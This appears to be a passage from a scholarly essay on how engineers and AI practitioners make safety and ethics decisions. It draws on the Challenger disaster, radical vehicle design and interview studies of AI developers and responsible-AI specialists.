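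The rule about guards has nothing to do with stress, though, so it makes as much sense for a composite trailer as for a steel one. The engineers passed over it along with the rules that no longer applied. They considered a trailer safe if its structure would not fail during use.

This definition matched what the engineers knew. More than half of them had a master's degree in aerospace engineering, and the company had long experience with lightweight composites. This background gave them sensible norms, such as adding material only where it supports a load and never simply copying the shape of a metal design. But nobody at the company had experience with traffic safety, so it had no norms for it. The engineers still decided where to put the trailer's heavy and stiff parts, which determines what hits other road users in a collision. They thought of these traffic safety decisions only as structural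 ones.

The trailer case is more worrying than the car case. The car team studied the accepted test and gave reasons for rejecting it that outsiders could dispute. The trailer team had no such reasons to give about cyclists, because its idea of safety didn't include them. The formal methods in the previous section would have helped only if someone had first listed cyclists among the people to consider.

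### Trust without compliance

Van Gorp and Van de Poel argue that people who cross a bridge may have good grounds to trust its engineers, even though they cannot check the strength calculations, because the engineers follow rules that society has approved through recognized procedures. These rules bring moral considerations into a design even if the engineer has no interest in ethics. In radical design, much depends on whether the engineers themselves think about moral considerations, so they bear more of the responsibility. The public has not approved their team norms, so its trust must rest on something other than compliance.

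Van Gorp and Van de Poel do not settle what that should be, but suggest that engineers might have to consider perspectives from outside their team. In the trailer case, a cyclist at one design meeting would probably have raised the subject of guards. Outside views might have changed less in the car case, since that team had already thought about traffic and disagreed with the experts.

Complying with the rules does not fully justify trust either. 4TU.Ethics notes that it is unclear whether everyone affected by the rules accepts them. Van Gorp and Van de Poel cite crash rules, which tend to focus on people inside the car and pay little attention to cyclists and pedestrians. They conclude that radical design can be morally justified when there are good reasons to doubt the existing rules. A team may even rethink the whole design because it thinks a rule leads to bad products, as the car team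 did. But a team that merely finds a rule inconvenient can make the same claim, so someone outside the team should judge the reasons.

Van Gorp and Van de Poel expect the difference between normal and radical design to hold well beyond their four cases. They argue that the law gives engineers a strong incentive to follow rules where they exist, and that detailed rules often do not fit a radical design, as with the driverless vehicle. This is persuasive, but four projects cannot show how often teams overlook something as important as traffic safety, and these four do not show whether team norms lead to safe products. The trailer was still a feasibility study, so it had no accident record to check the engineers' judgement against.

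### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

The *Challenger* disaster has a very full accident record. The space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew. Rubber-like O-rings should have sealed the joints of its booster rockets, but they failed, and hot gas penetrated the wall of a booster.

A presidential commission found that O-rings had been damaged on shuttle flights for years. The night before the Challenger launch, the contractor's engineers had warned in a teleconference that cold weather might affect the rings, but NASA managers went ahead. The commission's report described broken rules and schedule pressure. The managers appeared to have knowingly taken a risk, and the press spread this explanation.

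In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), the sociologist Diane Vaughan recounts that she chose to study the Challenger disaster because she wanted an example of organizational misconduct. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined the most controversial of the alleged rule violations and found that the people involved had followed NASA's rules. She gave up her hypothesis and reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985. Her sources included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and her own interviews. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that a mistake, not misconduct, caused the disaster.

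This is unusually good evidence about how engineers decide. NASA's engineers wrote their risk assessments before the launches, so knowledge of the disaster could not influence what they wrote. The interviews are weaker in this respect because they took place after the disaster. Vaughan's conclusion is also more credible because she had expected to find the opposite.

The joint was unprecedented, so engineers had no established standard for how much damage it could safely take. They had to work this out as they flew. Their decisions followed a cycle:

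1. Engineers noticed a sign of possible danger, such as a damaged O-ring.
2. NASA officially acknowledged the danger.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. NASA officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew again.

In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that when engineers first found damage to an O-ring, they ran tests and thought they understood the cause. The next launch went well, but after a few more the damage came back. Each time, a second O-ring kept the gas from escaping. NASA waived the requirements for the O-rings, which in effect made it acceptable to fly with minimal erosion. Even the worst erosion so far had not made a joint fail, so engineers began to work on the problem without much urgency.

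The cycle was flawed because each review started from what the previous one had accepted. In an invented example, if every review allowed damage up to 25 percent worse than the last review allowed, five reviews would roughly triple the limit. NASA changed its view of what was acceptable in much this way, without noticing how far it had moved. Someone who had compared the latest damage with the original expectations would have seen a large departure.

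Vaughan calls this process the *normalization of deviance*, in which an organization comes to accept repeated departures from its own safety expectations as normal. The word "deviance" reflects how outsiders saw the decisions after the accident, but the people making them had come to treat flying with some erosion as ordinary practice.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings were hard to recognize at the time. Some were mixed, since a flight with damage might be followed by one with little or none, which engineers took as proof that a repair had worked. Others were weak because damage beyond the accepted range came from such unusual circumstances that engineers did not expect it to happen again. Eventually the damage became so frequent that it seemed to confirm that the joint was behaving as predicted. The warnings also competed for attention with many other anomalies, as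 the shuttle was still experimental and many parts did something unexpected on every mission.

On the night of the teleconference, the engineers who objected to launching in the cold did not have enough data to persuade the managers, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The commission partly blamed the earlier failure of managers and engineers to analyse the flight history carefully. They had seen little reason to do so because they had judged each case of damage acceptable for years.

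Vaughan's account does not clear NASA of blame. The managers' compliance with the rules shows that they did not cheat, but not whether they should have listened to the engineers. Her account and the commission's agree that people took more risk partly because earlier flights had survived. They disagree mainly on whether those people knew they were gambling.

### Why nobody stopped it

Before each launch, a NASA Flight Readiness Review examined the engineering risk assessments at four levels. Senior officials and specialists from other fields depended on the project's own engineers for information and analysis, so when those engineers judged the O-rings safe to fly, their conclusion became the basis for the assessment at the next level. In other respects, the review looks well suited to catching this kind of mistake, because it was open to everyone and participants were supposed to challenge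 one another.

Vaughan uses the term *structural secrecy* for the way NASA's organization obscured how serious the damage was, even though nobody hid it and everyone at the agency knew about it. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority and could not run their own tests to challenge an assessment. An outside safety panel was independent but visited infrequently.

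Money and deadlines also had an effect, but a less direct one than the story of reckless managers suggests. NASA stopped flights for problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. It was less willing to stop for an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate, because a thorough analysis would have taken time and money. People accepted this more easily because they had followed every procedure, which convinced them that they had done everything possible for safety.

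In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after a piece of foam struck it during launch. Foam had come loose on earlier flights, and engineers had repeatedly judged this safe. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme manager held up a piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it." The official investigation found strong parallels with *Challenger*.

The parallels make it less likely that the O-ring decisions were a freak event. But *Columbia* is not an independent test of the theory. As Vaughan has written, the investigators invited her to join them as a researcher, and she wrote a chapter of their report. Both accidents also happened at NASA, which had never fixed some of the causes of the first. After *Challenger*, for example, the commission called for a safety office with authority over all of NASA's safety work, but NASA did not give the office direct authority.

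### Informal rules and hindsight

In "Unruly Technology" (1988), published before Vaughan's book, the British sociologist Brian Wynne questioned the public belief that experts operate technology by clear rules and that accidents happen when somebody breaks them. He argued that in practice experts constantly have to judge unclear situations and develop informal, practical rules to keep things running, and that the official rules tend to follow practice as it changes. Similarly, on a small scale, the piping engineers used company standards for accident scenarios to fill a gap in the official rules.

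If Wynne is right, an investigator who looks for departures from the official rules will find them almost anywhere, even in places that never have an accident. Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) makes this point about Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988, killing a flight attendant. Investigators blamed deficient maintenance, but the airline protested that the aircraft met the relevant requirements and that its maintenance was not unusual. Downer cites Wynne to argue that technical work, whenever it is examined closely, proves messier than its idealized portrayal.

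Downer thinks the more important failure was in the engineers' knowledge. They had divided the aircraft's skin into 10-by-10-inch panels, bordered by straps meant to redirect a crack. They expected a tear to open one panel like a flap and release the pressure safely, and their design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. This belief was wrong, although it was logical and well-founded. Downer calls such cases *epistemic accidents* and thinks they are more likely in highly innovative systems. If so, an accident in radical design is weaker evidence of bad judgement than one in normal design, because careful engineers will sometimes be wrong about things nobody yet understands.

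Downer's argument also exposes a limit of studies like Vaughan's, which begin with a disaster and work backwards. They can show how a group of engineers persuaded itself to accept a risk, but not how many other groups did the same and were right. In hindsight, the O-rings stand out from all the other anomalies that NASA accepted. To know how dangerous it is to accept an anomaly, a researcher would also have to count the accepted anomalies that never caused harm, and such counts are rare.

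Vaughan rejects the rule that researchers can't generalize from a single case. She compares similar processes in very different settings, such as companies, police departments and families, and looks for differences as well as similarities. She also insists on explaining each case from its own evidence first, because the case may turn out not to be an example of what the researcher expected, as happened to her with *Challenger*. Her method is a reasonable way to find out whether the same process occurs in software, but it doesn't justify assuming so in advance.

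A team that keeps loosening a chatbot's filter because nothing bad seems to have happened would be reasoning much as NASA did. The team could reverse the change in minutes, whereas NASA could not call back a shuttle after launch. But NASA's engineers could recover a used booster and examine the damaged ring, and the team would seldom get such feedback. If the team treats the absence of complaints as evidence of safety, it has weaker grounds for confidence than NASA had.

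## What interviews show about how practitioners reason

AI companies seldom publish records like the ones Vaughan read at NASA, so researchers have mostly studied how practitioners reason by asking them.

Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, interviewed 11 people about choices for which law, company policy and moral intuition give no clear answer. The participants develop, market or sell AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision. Each 30-minute interview covered three invented dilemmas with ten parts in all. Roberts did the work as a student research project at Dartmouth College, and Zarrin, who directs a Microsoft research hub, was one of the advisers.

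In one dilemma, an agent assigns jobs to field workers according to their past performance, location and availability. Tests show that some workers get more jobs than others, and the gap may grow by itself over time. An engineer could change the algorithm, but the schedule would become less efficient. The interviewer asked what the right approach was and then made the case harder:

- Customers start using the agent's recommendations to judge workers' performance, which affects bonuses and promotions and can cost people their jobs.
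- The agent turns out to favour people who will work overtime and irregular hours, and therefore men, younger workers and people without children.
- Some of the affected workers accuse the company of discrimination in the press, although the agent passed every required review.

Physical danger hardly comes up in these cases. Roberts and Zarrin list safety among the values at stake in only one dilemma, about a sales agent. The scheduling case is still a safety trade-off in the broad sense, because the company can protect some workers from harm only by giving up efficiency.

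Roberts and Zarrin expected participants to weigh twelve responsible-AI values, such as fairness, privacy and performance, taken from a survey by Jakesch and colleagues. Most participants rarely appealed to these values, although the interviewer mentioned at the start that the dilemmas touched on twelve values. Many talked about the law, company policy or business practices in their own jobs.

The answers fell into three patterns. People who used *customer-centric* reasoning held that the company owes its customers a lawful and reliable tool, and that customers are responsible for how they use it. A software engineer asked about Microsoft's note-taking program, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" People who used *design-centric* reasoning looked for a safeguard to build in, such as a way for the agent to detect that its strategy is going wrong. Another software engineer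 said, "A human needs to review this information and make an educated decision". People who used *ethics-centric* reasoning appealed openly to right and wrong and asked for more than the law requires. A product manager said, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong."

These patterns could lead to different decisions about the schedule. A customer-centric engineer might let each customer choose between an efficient schedule and one that spreads jobs evenly. A design-centric engineer might require a manager to check the agent's recommendations before they affect anyone's pay. An ethics-centric engineer might spread the jobs evenly regardless of what the customer wanted.

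Most participants relied mainly on one pattern of reasoning. The product manager who said that something can be wrong without being illegal used ethical reasoning in eight of the ten parts. Few people combined all three patterns, so Roberts and Zarrin recommend that companies build teams of people who reason differently. They did not test whether such teams make better decisions.

### How firm the three patterns are

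Eleven people are too few to show how common each pattern is, as Roberts and Zarrin acknowledge. With ten parts in half an hour, participants also had at most three minutes for each. The cases were invented, so nobody had to tell a real customer that the schedule would become less efficient.

The interview script may have suggested some of the reasoning to participants. In the sales dilemma, an agent meets its targets with pushy but legal tactics. The interviewer reports a colleague's view that customers should choose the tactics as long as they are legal, and mentions a "dial" that would let them do so. The interviewer then asks whether an agent should meet a higher standard than human sellers. These prompts closely match the customer-centric, design-centric and ethics-centric patterns. An applied scientist whom Roberts and Zarrin quote as ethics-centric said that AI should meet a higher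 standard than human intelligence, which nearly repeats the question. But the script cannot easily explain why different participants responded to different prompts, so the patterns probably reflect some real difference between participants.

Sorting the answers required interpretation. Roberts and Zarrin transcribed the interviews, labelled passages of reasoning, grouped similar labels and revised the groups. They report no independent check by a second person, and they suggest one for future research. Without that check, a researcher who already saw a participant as ethics-centric might have read that person's next answer the same way, which would make participants look more consistent than they were.

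The categories also overlap. Roberts and Zarrin include compliance in the definition of customer-centric reasoning but also use it to describe design-centric reasoning. One answer can contain both a design and an ethical reason for it, such as building in human approval to be fair to parents. One product manager who was usually customer-centric made an ethical argument in the sales case, but only because it suited the company's long-term interests, so the answer could count as either customer-centric or ethical.

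The labels given to Participant 3, an engineering manager, show how uncertain the sorting is. A table in the paper uses the manager's remark that the agent itself needs a mechanism to detect a bad strategy as an example of design-centric reasoning, but the discussion describes Participant 3 as having "remained Customer-focused". The paper does not explain the difference. The manager may have been mostly customer-centric and given one design-centric answer, or one of the labels may be a mistake.

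This makes it harder to accept another suggestion in the paper, that people in technical roles often lean towards design-centric reasoning. The engineer who compared the agent to OneNote illustrates customer-centric reasoning, while Participant 7, a product manager, was consistently design-centric. With so few participants, reclassifying one manager could change the apparent link between role and reasoning.

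The finding that people rarely used the twelve values is firmer. Roberts leaned towards an ethics of values and was surprised by the answers, which makes the finding more credible, as with Vaughan's study of *Challenger*. But Roberts and Zarrin give no figures, and the finding depends heavily on what counts as using a value. Their list includes human autonomy and accountability, and a person who wants the customer to decide, or a human to approve, may care about those values without naming them.

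### Where developers turn when they are unsure

In *The ethical wisdom of AI developers*, Griffin, Green and Welie (2024) asked developers about their real experiences. Griffin interviewed 40 developers around the world between February and October 2022, after recruiting them on LinkedIn. They worked in fields including agriculture, finance and defence, and 22 had doctorates.

Of the 37 developers who answered the question, 27 said they had worked on data or a model in the previous five years without being sure which choice was ethical. Griffin asked these people where they had gone for help and the others where they would go.

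| Source of help | Developers who named it |
|---|---|
| Colleagues or team members | 15 |
| Their manager, or higher management | 11 |
| Nowhere to go | 9 |
| Friends and family | 5 |
| Experts inside or outside the company | 4 |
| Mentors | 3 |
| Social media | 3 |
| People the system affects | 1 |
| A code of ethics | 0 |

People could give several answers, and the table mixes what they did with what they thought they would do. The last row is still surprising, because the paper counts nearly 100 codes of ethics for AI, and computing societies wrote their own codes partly for cases the law doesn't cover.

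If practitioners usually get advice from colleagues, different teams may well answer the same question differently. The nine practitioners interviewed in *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025) described something similar, with teams or companies setting their own definitions of fairness when there was no formal oversight.

One of Griffin's interviewees, a research scientist, described a conflict similar to the one in lending. Companies used to follow guidance against collecting data on race unless a product needed it. Newer guidance encourages them to ensure that products work equally well for all races. To check this, the scientist could infer people's race from other information, but that raises ethical problems too. The scientist could consult in-house policy staff who worked with researchers from philosophy and social science. The scientist could also challenge the staff's guidance,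 but said that people in a hurry simply follow it.

A robotics researcher worried that their work might eventually put members of their own community out of work. The only advice available was on how to make a grant proposal sound good.

The study has several limitations. People who volunteer for an interview about ethics have probably thought about it more than most, so 27 out of 37 may be too high for developers in general. Griffin and the interviewees agreed not to discuss specific projects or companies, to protect the interviewees from their employers, so nobody can compare their accounts with what happened. The interviews also ended the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about the choices developers have since faced with chatbots.

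### Trade-offs at a research agency

An earlier CSIRO study covers trade-offs within a design in more detail. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 of the agency's scientists and engineers between February and April 2021. Before the interview, each participant received a summary of the Australian government's eight voluntary principles. Participants picked the three or four that mattered most in their work and explained how they had dealt with them.

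Many of them saw a trade-off between privacy and a model's usefulness, because removing personal details from data or adding random noise may make the model worse. One participant called this "the real challenge that we are always dealing with". Some avoided it by using artificial data or choosing data that raised no privacy concerns. In genomics, institutions could work together without handing over their data because the calculations were split among many machines. The participant who described this said that the machines worked on separate portions of the genome for speed rather than safety, so the privacy benefit was partly a by-product.

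Participants also had to choose between accurate models and models they could explain. One team accepted slightly lower performance because the better model would have been harder to explain. A member of that team recalled that stakeholders at a first meeting wanted to see the risk profiles behind the scores, and nobody asked how well the algorithm predicted. Another participant considered explanations a temporary need: "Once I know that it works most of the time I don't need explainability". Both were thinking about what makes people trust a system, but they drew opposite conclusions, and neither said how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation.

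Participants here also disagreed about how far a maker's responsibility extends, the question behind the OneNote remark. One said that the creator of a technology is as responsible for what happens to it as the people who decide how to use it. Another said that developers can't control whether a system still works in ten years and "shouldn't really care about it". These interviews took place years before those of Roberts and Zarrin and in a public research agency, which makes it more likely that practitioners really are divided on this question.

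Some participants had found gaps in the rules. A specialist in autonomous systems explained that drone regulations require a remote pilot who can take over at any time, and asked what happens if the pilot flicks the switch and the drone does not respond. The rule assumes that a human is in control, as the Dutch requirement for a driver did. Another participant, thinking of uses such as facial recognition, said that "everybody has a comfort line" and that it has nothing to do with privacy, fairness or the other listed issues.

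Sanderson and colleagues coded their interviews more carefully than Roberts and Zarrin, since three interviewers with different backgrounds checked the themes independently. But they gave participants the principles beforehand and used the same principles as headings for their analysis. Participants were therefore bound to talk about privacy and explainability. The interviews cannot show whether they would think in those terms unprompted, and the answers Roberts and Zarrin got suggest that many would not.

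### What developers take "safety" to mean

Many engineers now build products on a model that someone else trained, and researchers call them *downstream developers*. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues interviewed 18 of them for about an hour each and analysed 16 of the interviews. The interviews began with an open question about the developers' views on AI safety.

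The developers answered by listing faults. One named privacy and *hallucination*, in which a model makes up false statements. Another mentioned answers that are offensive or break local laws. A third listed racist outputs, stolen data, bugs in code that people copy from a model, and *jailbreaking*, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions.

The interviewers partly shaped this result. When developers brought up indirect harms, such as carbon emissions or a superintelligence that replaces humans, the interviewers steered them back to technical failures. The opening answers probably came before any steering, so the developers' habit of describing safety in terms of faults seems genuine. But some developers evidently had wider worries, which the analysis leaves out.

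Treating safety problems as faults gives engineers something to test for, and 14 of the 16 interviewees described such tests. Some tests were casual. One developer asked the model a few random questions to see whether its answers were safe, and said, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough". An engineer can count hallucinations without knowing how many are acceptable, and the car's detector has the same problem.

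Lists of faults can also leave out how people use a product. Only six of the 16 raised irresponsible or unintended use, such as relying on uncertified software for medical purposes. In a follow-up survey of 86 practitioners, this was the lowest rated of eight concerns, though it still scored 4.21 out of 5 for importance. Gao and colleagues then classified 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms, and found such use in 270 of them. The database draws on public submissions and news coverage, which seldom reveal a fault in the training data, so it can't show how common each problem is. Still, the mismatch between practitioners' concerns and the recorded incidents resembles the case of the composite trailer, whose designers understood structures but overlooked cyclists.

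When the rules were vague, some developers decided for themselves. One worked under a policy against any "untrusted third-party library". The policy didn't make clear which libraries were untrusted, "so sometimes we need to decide by ourselves", the developer said.

Others relied on somebody else's judgement. A developer who handled customer data asked the legal or compliance team and said, "if they say no, I just stop". Another said that many people choose a model from Meta and added, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". The legal or compliance team at least looks at the particular project, whereas a developer can learn little from a company's reputation about whether its model suits a particular use.

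### Resemblances to the formal methods

None of these researchers set out to test whether practitioners use casuistry or principlism. Griffin and colleagues mention both as approaches already in use, but only as background, and do not look for either in the interviews. Any match between the interviews and either approach therefore depends partly on interpretation.

The reasoning in the CSIRO interviews looks most like principlism, because participants named two values and described giving up some of one for the other. They also looked for designs that avoid the conflict, which is close to Beauchamp and Childress's condition that no morally better option exists. But participants said less about the other conditions, such as limiting the damage to the value being traded away, and they had been given the principles beforehand.

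The OneNote remark resembles casuistry. The engineer started from a case that seems settled, that the makers of a note-taking program are not to blame for a robbery planned in it, and applied the same verdict to AI agents. A casuist would also ask how the cases differ. OneNote records a plan the robber has already made, whereas the sales agent found its own way to "beat" the bonus system. That difference seems to matter for blame, and the engineer's comparison does not account for it.

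One CSIRO participant made a similar comparison with air travel, where passengers fly without understanding how an aircraft works. But regulators certify aircraft, and most AI systems have no such certificate. People in the interviews do reason by analogy, but without the careful comparison of cases that casuistry requires.

A developer in Gao and colleagues' study said that people who label data for a model may disagree about what is correct, and that resolving the disagreement can take months. This can make it hard to obtain the settled cases that casuistry needs. The members of Toulmin's commission, by contrast, came close to agreement on almost every case. Some of the disputed labels may have concerned facts rather than ethics, but a team using examples to set a chatbot's filter would face the same problem.

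Practical wisdom is the hardest of the three to identify. Colleagues were the most common source of help in Griffin's interviews, and engineers may ask them because they want an experienced person's judgment. But they may also ask because colleagues are nearby, or because it feels safer than asking a manager. Griffin and colleagues doubt that the advice is usually wise. The "comfort line" could also come from either long experience or habit, and an interview can't establish which.

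### Missing training or ill-fitting methods

Practitioners seldom reason as the formal methods recommend, and one explanation is that nobody taught them how. Griffin and colleagues, who hold this view, follow Aristotle in treating practical wisdom as the will to do right combined with the skill to do it. They argue that developers have the will but lack ethical skill suited to their field.

The interviewees had received little training in ethics. Eleven had none, and 12 had some at university, but only one of these had taken a course devoted to ethics. Sixteen said they had been trained at work, but only in research integrity, data security and privacy. (Some people belong to more than one group.) All 38 who answered the question thought developers should learn about ethics, though many disliked the idea of a separate course. One thought fellow students would have skipped such a class. Participants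 preferred to deal with ethics as part of their daily work, ideally with help from specialists.

Griffin and colleagues infer that developers lack skill largely from their lack of training, which leaves a gap in the argument. They did not assess developers' answers to a test case or compare people who had studied ethics with people who had not. They acknowledge that practical wisdom is hard to measure.

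The other explanation is that the methods do not fit the decisions. Sanderson and colleagues found that high-level principles seem written more for users and the people a system affects than for developers, and they propose adding design notes that tell developers what to do. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, 79 percent of practitioners agreed that interpreting risk policies is a challenge. The scientist who needed data on race had recognized that the two sets of guidance conflicted and had experts to consult, so more training in ethics would probably not have resolved the conflict.

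Engineers do not necessarily reason well without the methods, even if the methods fit poorly. The comparison with OneNote stops where it needs more work, and training in how to compare cases might have helped.

The two explanations make different predictions. If developers lack training, those who have studied ethics should make better use of the existing principles than those who have not. If the principles fit design decisions badly, both groups should struggle, and both should do better with a method written for those decisions. Researchers could give both groups the same case and ask judges who don't know the developers' backgrounds to rate their reasoning, but none of these interviewers did.

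For now, each explanation seems to suit a different part of the problem. Griffin and colleagues say developers very often see their choices as purely technical, and training could help them notice that a setting affects people. Training would help less with choosing the setting, because the formal methods also do not determine how many wrongful refusals to accept to stop one harmful request.

Neither explanation covers a developer who sees the problem and can't act on it. One of Griffin's interviewees worked on a model that set credit limits for people with no credit history, and noticed that it lent much less to women than to men. The developer told the boss, who answered, "Ah, it is what it is."

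*Excuses, excuses* (2025), an article on the professional identity of AI developers, draws on existing studies to argue that developers feel responsible for more than their assigned role but have no strong community to scrutinize the ethics of their choices. Griffin's table is consistent with this, since nine developers had nowhere to go for help and only four could ask an expert. Asking a teammate is a poor substitute, because people who work on the same system may overlook the same things.

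## What interviews and fieldwork show about who decides

An engineer's good reasoning matters less if someone else makes the decision, as the boss did with the credit model that lent less to women. An engineer who notices an open safety question may settle it alone or with teammates, take it to a manager or specialist, or drop it. Researchers have interviewed people at different stages of this process, but none of the main studies followed a single question from start to finish.

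### Questions that engineers settle themselves

In *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) asked who practitioners think is responsible for the ethics of an AI system. They interviewed 21 people in Australia, seven each from companies, the public sector and universities. The participants' projects included government chatbots, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons.

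Participants assigned responsibility to a range of parties. Many put the law first. One said that organizations ask whether something is legal before they ask whether it is ethical, and described the ethical question as "nebulous" and "nice to think about". Others relied on their employer. One described their company as "highly, highly ethical" but couldn't remember what the letters in its motto stood for. Another participant, who advised clients on the options, said that "ultimately, it's up to the client".

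Participants also passed some responsibility to users and to the system itself. One compared their company to a gun maker, much as the engineer in Roberts and Zarrin's study compared AI agents to OneNote. Another imagined defending a fatal medical error by showing that the team had done a proper safety analysis and missed the fault only because the system was so complicated.

Yet participants had a good deal of control while building the system. Clients and executives told them "what to do, not how to do it", and often could not follow the technical details. One participant said accountability never came up with clients because the clients did not understand the algorithms. Practical limits also shaped many choices. An academic who wanted to improve a system explained, "I have only got the afternoon".

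When an instruction is vague, people can miss the serious choice it involves. One participant said that executives ask data scientists to maximize profit or clicks and give them no moral guidance. In the participant's example, the company's advertisements end up on a neo-Nazi site because the site's visitors often click on them, although nobody at the company wanted to support the site. The same thing could happen with a chatbot's filter. If a manager asks for a product that is safe but not annoying, and an engineer picks the filter's cut-off, each may believe the other has decided how many nurses to turn away.

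Participants were reluctant to discuss particular systems, so the study shows where they place responsibility but not who made any given decision. Some may have been making excuses, but several worried about their own part, including one who said practitioners often make trade-offs "naively and in line with our own experiences".

### Persuading a product team

Some companies employ specialists in responsible AI who can advise engineers. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, 21 of whom focused on this work, and about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars. These events were public, so the study depends on the interviews for what happens inside companies. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

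Most product teams told the specialists they would be happy to help. But leaders set the launch dates, product managers controlled the time and money, and teams usually didn't have to follow a specialist's recommendations. Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when changes were hard to make. Some reacted defensively to criticism. Others accepted it but said they wouldn't act on it, or tried to hand all the work back to the specialist.

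Ali and colleagues call the specialists "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win support through persuasion. The interviews document several informal tactics:

- Dave, who worked in trust and safety, found out whose opinion carried most weight on a team and made sure that the right people were in the room when he presented his results. (All the names are pseudonyms.)
- Kate, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics". She told teams that she was there to help them make a better product.
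- Some specialists built automated tools that took a team little effort to use.
- Others reassured teams in advance that a fairer model would not have to be less accurate.

These tactics sometimes worked, but they made the outcome depend on personal relationships. Specialists put most effort into teams that cared and sometimes gave up on teams that didn't, so a team that ignored a danger could get the least help. Companies also reorganized often, which could break up these relationships. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried.

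Presenting ethics as product quality also limits which problems a specialist can raise. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people in the United States who had worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. The specialists made the most progress when they could describe a concern as a regulatory or product-quality issue. Concerns that fitted neither description rarely got priority unless a crisis forced the company to act.

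This could distort decisions about a chatbot's filter. A nurse who gets a refusal is a dissatisfied customer, so a specialist can argue for her on grounds of quality. A poisoner's victim may never have used the product, so the specialist may find it harder to get the team to protect the victim unless the law covers the risk or a newspaper reports a case.

Specialists also chose projects partly to win support. They favoured widely used products, where they could claim to have helped many people, and small problems they could fix quickly. This is a sensible way for a new team to prove its worth, but the easiest problems to fix may not be the most dangerous.

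### Measuring a problem without the power to fix it

Ahlawat and colleagues found that specialists had much more control over identifying and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem need not interfere with the product team's goals, but fixing it may delay the launch. One specialist's team got a fairness measure built into the system the company used to test product changes. "Getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another," the specialist said.

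An applied scientist who joined a major project three months before its launch recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, but these did not by themselves give the scientist any authority over the product.

Companies could also demand evidence that specialists had no realistic way to get. James, an intern in the study by Ali and colleagues, worked at a company that made its money from users' engagement. His team had to show convincingly that the company would lose more money by leaving the platform alone than by slowing some activity on it. He doesn't think he ever saw evidence that strong there, and the company's default was to keep increasing engagement. The engineers who objected to launching *Challenger* in the cold also lacked the data to persuade their managers, so uncertainty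 favoured going ahead in that case too.

Sometimes the specialists whom engineers consulted had no answer either. When one specialist recommended software for checking fairness, engineers asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often no research finding or legal standard provided one.

Many of the specialists Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed seemed to think they lacked the background to make the final decision on a trade-off, and several were content to supply information. The applied scientist was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide, because a model also has to be useful and affordable.

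It is reasonable for specialists to inform and managers to decide, since an expert on one risk may know little about the product's benefits. But a product manager with a launch date has a stake in the decision, unlike the disinterested judge Rawls wanted. The arrangement works only if managers take the specialists' information seriously, and the specialists often did not know how managers had weighed it.

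Managers' own accounts are mostly missing. All 26 people in one study and 21 of the 25 in the other specialized in ethics or responsible AI. Deng and colleagues find that researchers across the field have paid too little attention to product managers, lawyers and executives. A manager who rejected a recommendation may have had a good reason that the specialist never heard or didn't accept. Specialists also can't say much about questions that never reached them.

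There may be many such questions. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director they call Siva, who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said the company was well managed and ethical problems rarely surfaced, although academics had criticized it several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six acquaintances are a very small sample, but a manager who doesn't know such a team exists can't ask it for advice.

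### The personal cost of raising a concern

Raising a concern can put a career at risk. Dave had started the ethics work at a previous company and left partly because he expected to discover a serious problem just before a launch and have to act as a whistleblower without any protection. He said people in this position often have to tell a team to cancel a product although they are too junior to make that decision. Another specialist, Sam, said arguing loudly for "more brakes" was risky because the company's process didn't provide for it.

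Employees who investigated possible harms could lose out even if they never clashed with anyone, because companies judged people by their contribution to launches and to measures such as revenue or monthly users, and time spent investigating could hurt both. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several companies, said that the people most committed to ethics work often belonged to marginalized groups. She felt that she had to speak up, but also to stay diplomatic when colleagues were hostile.

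Participants described risks they felt, so the study cannot show how often companies punish people for raising concerns. But the fear alone stops some people from taking their questions further. It also affected the research, as four of the 25 participants refused to let the interviewer record them, and people with worse experiences may have refused to take part at all.

Specialists also depended on leaders who could close their teams. Several people whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs in layoffs before or after the interview. One participant said that after their company laid off a senior ethics employee, it informally asked the participant to continue some of the work as a volunteer. An engineer at that company still had someone to ask, but that person had another job and even less power than the employee who had left.

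### From volunteers to procedures

Deng and colleagues find that studies of work before 2023 often described improvised efforts by individual advocates. Developers discovered possible bias "by happenstance" or began checking for it after "water cooler conversations". Some were told to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities", which is a narrower task than looking for harm. More recent studies describe specialized jobs, regular fairness testing, and documentation that counts towards some employees' performance targets.

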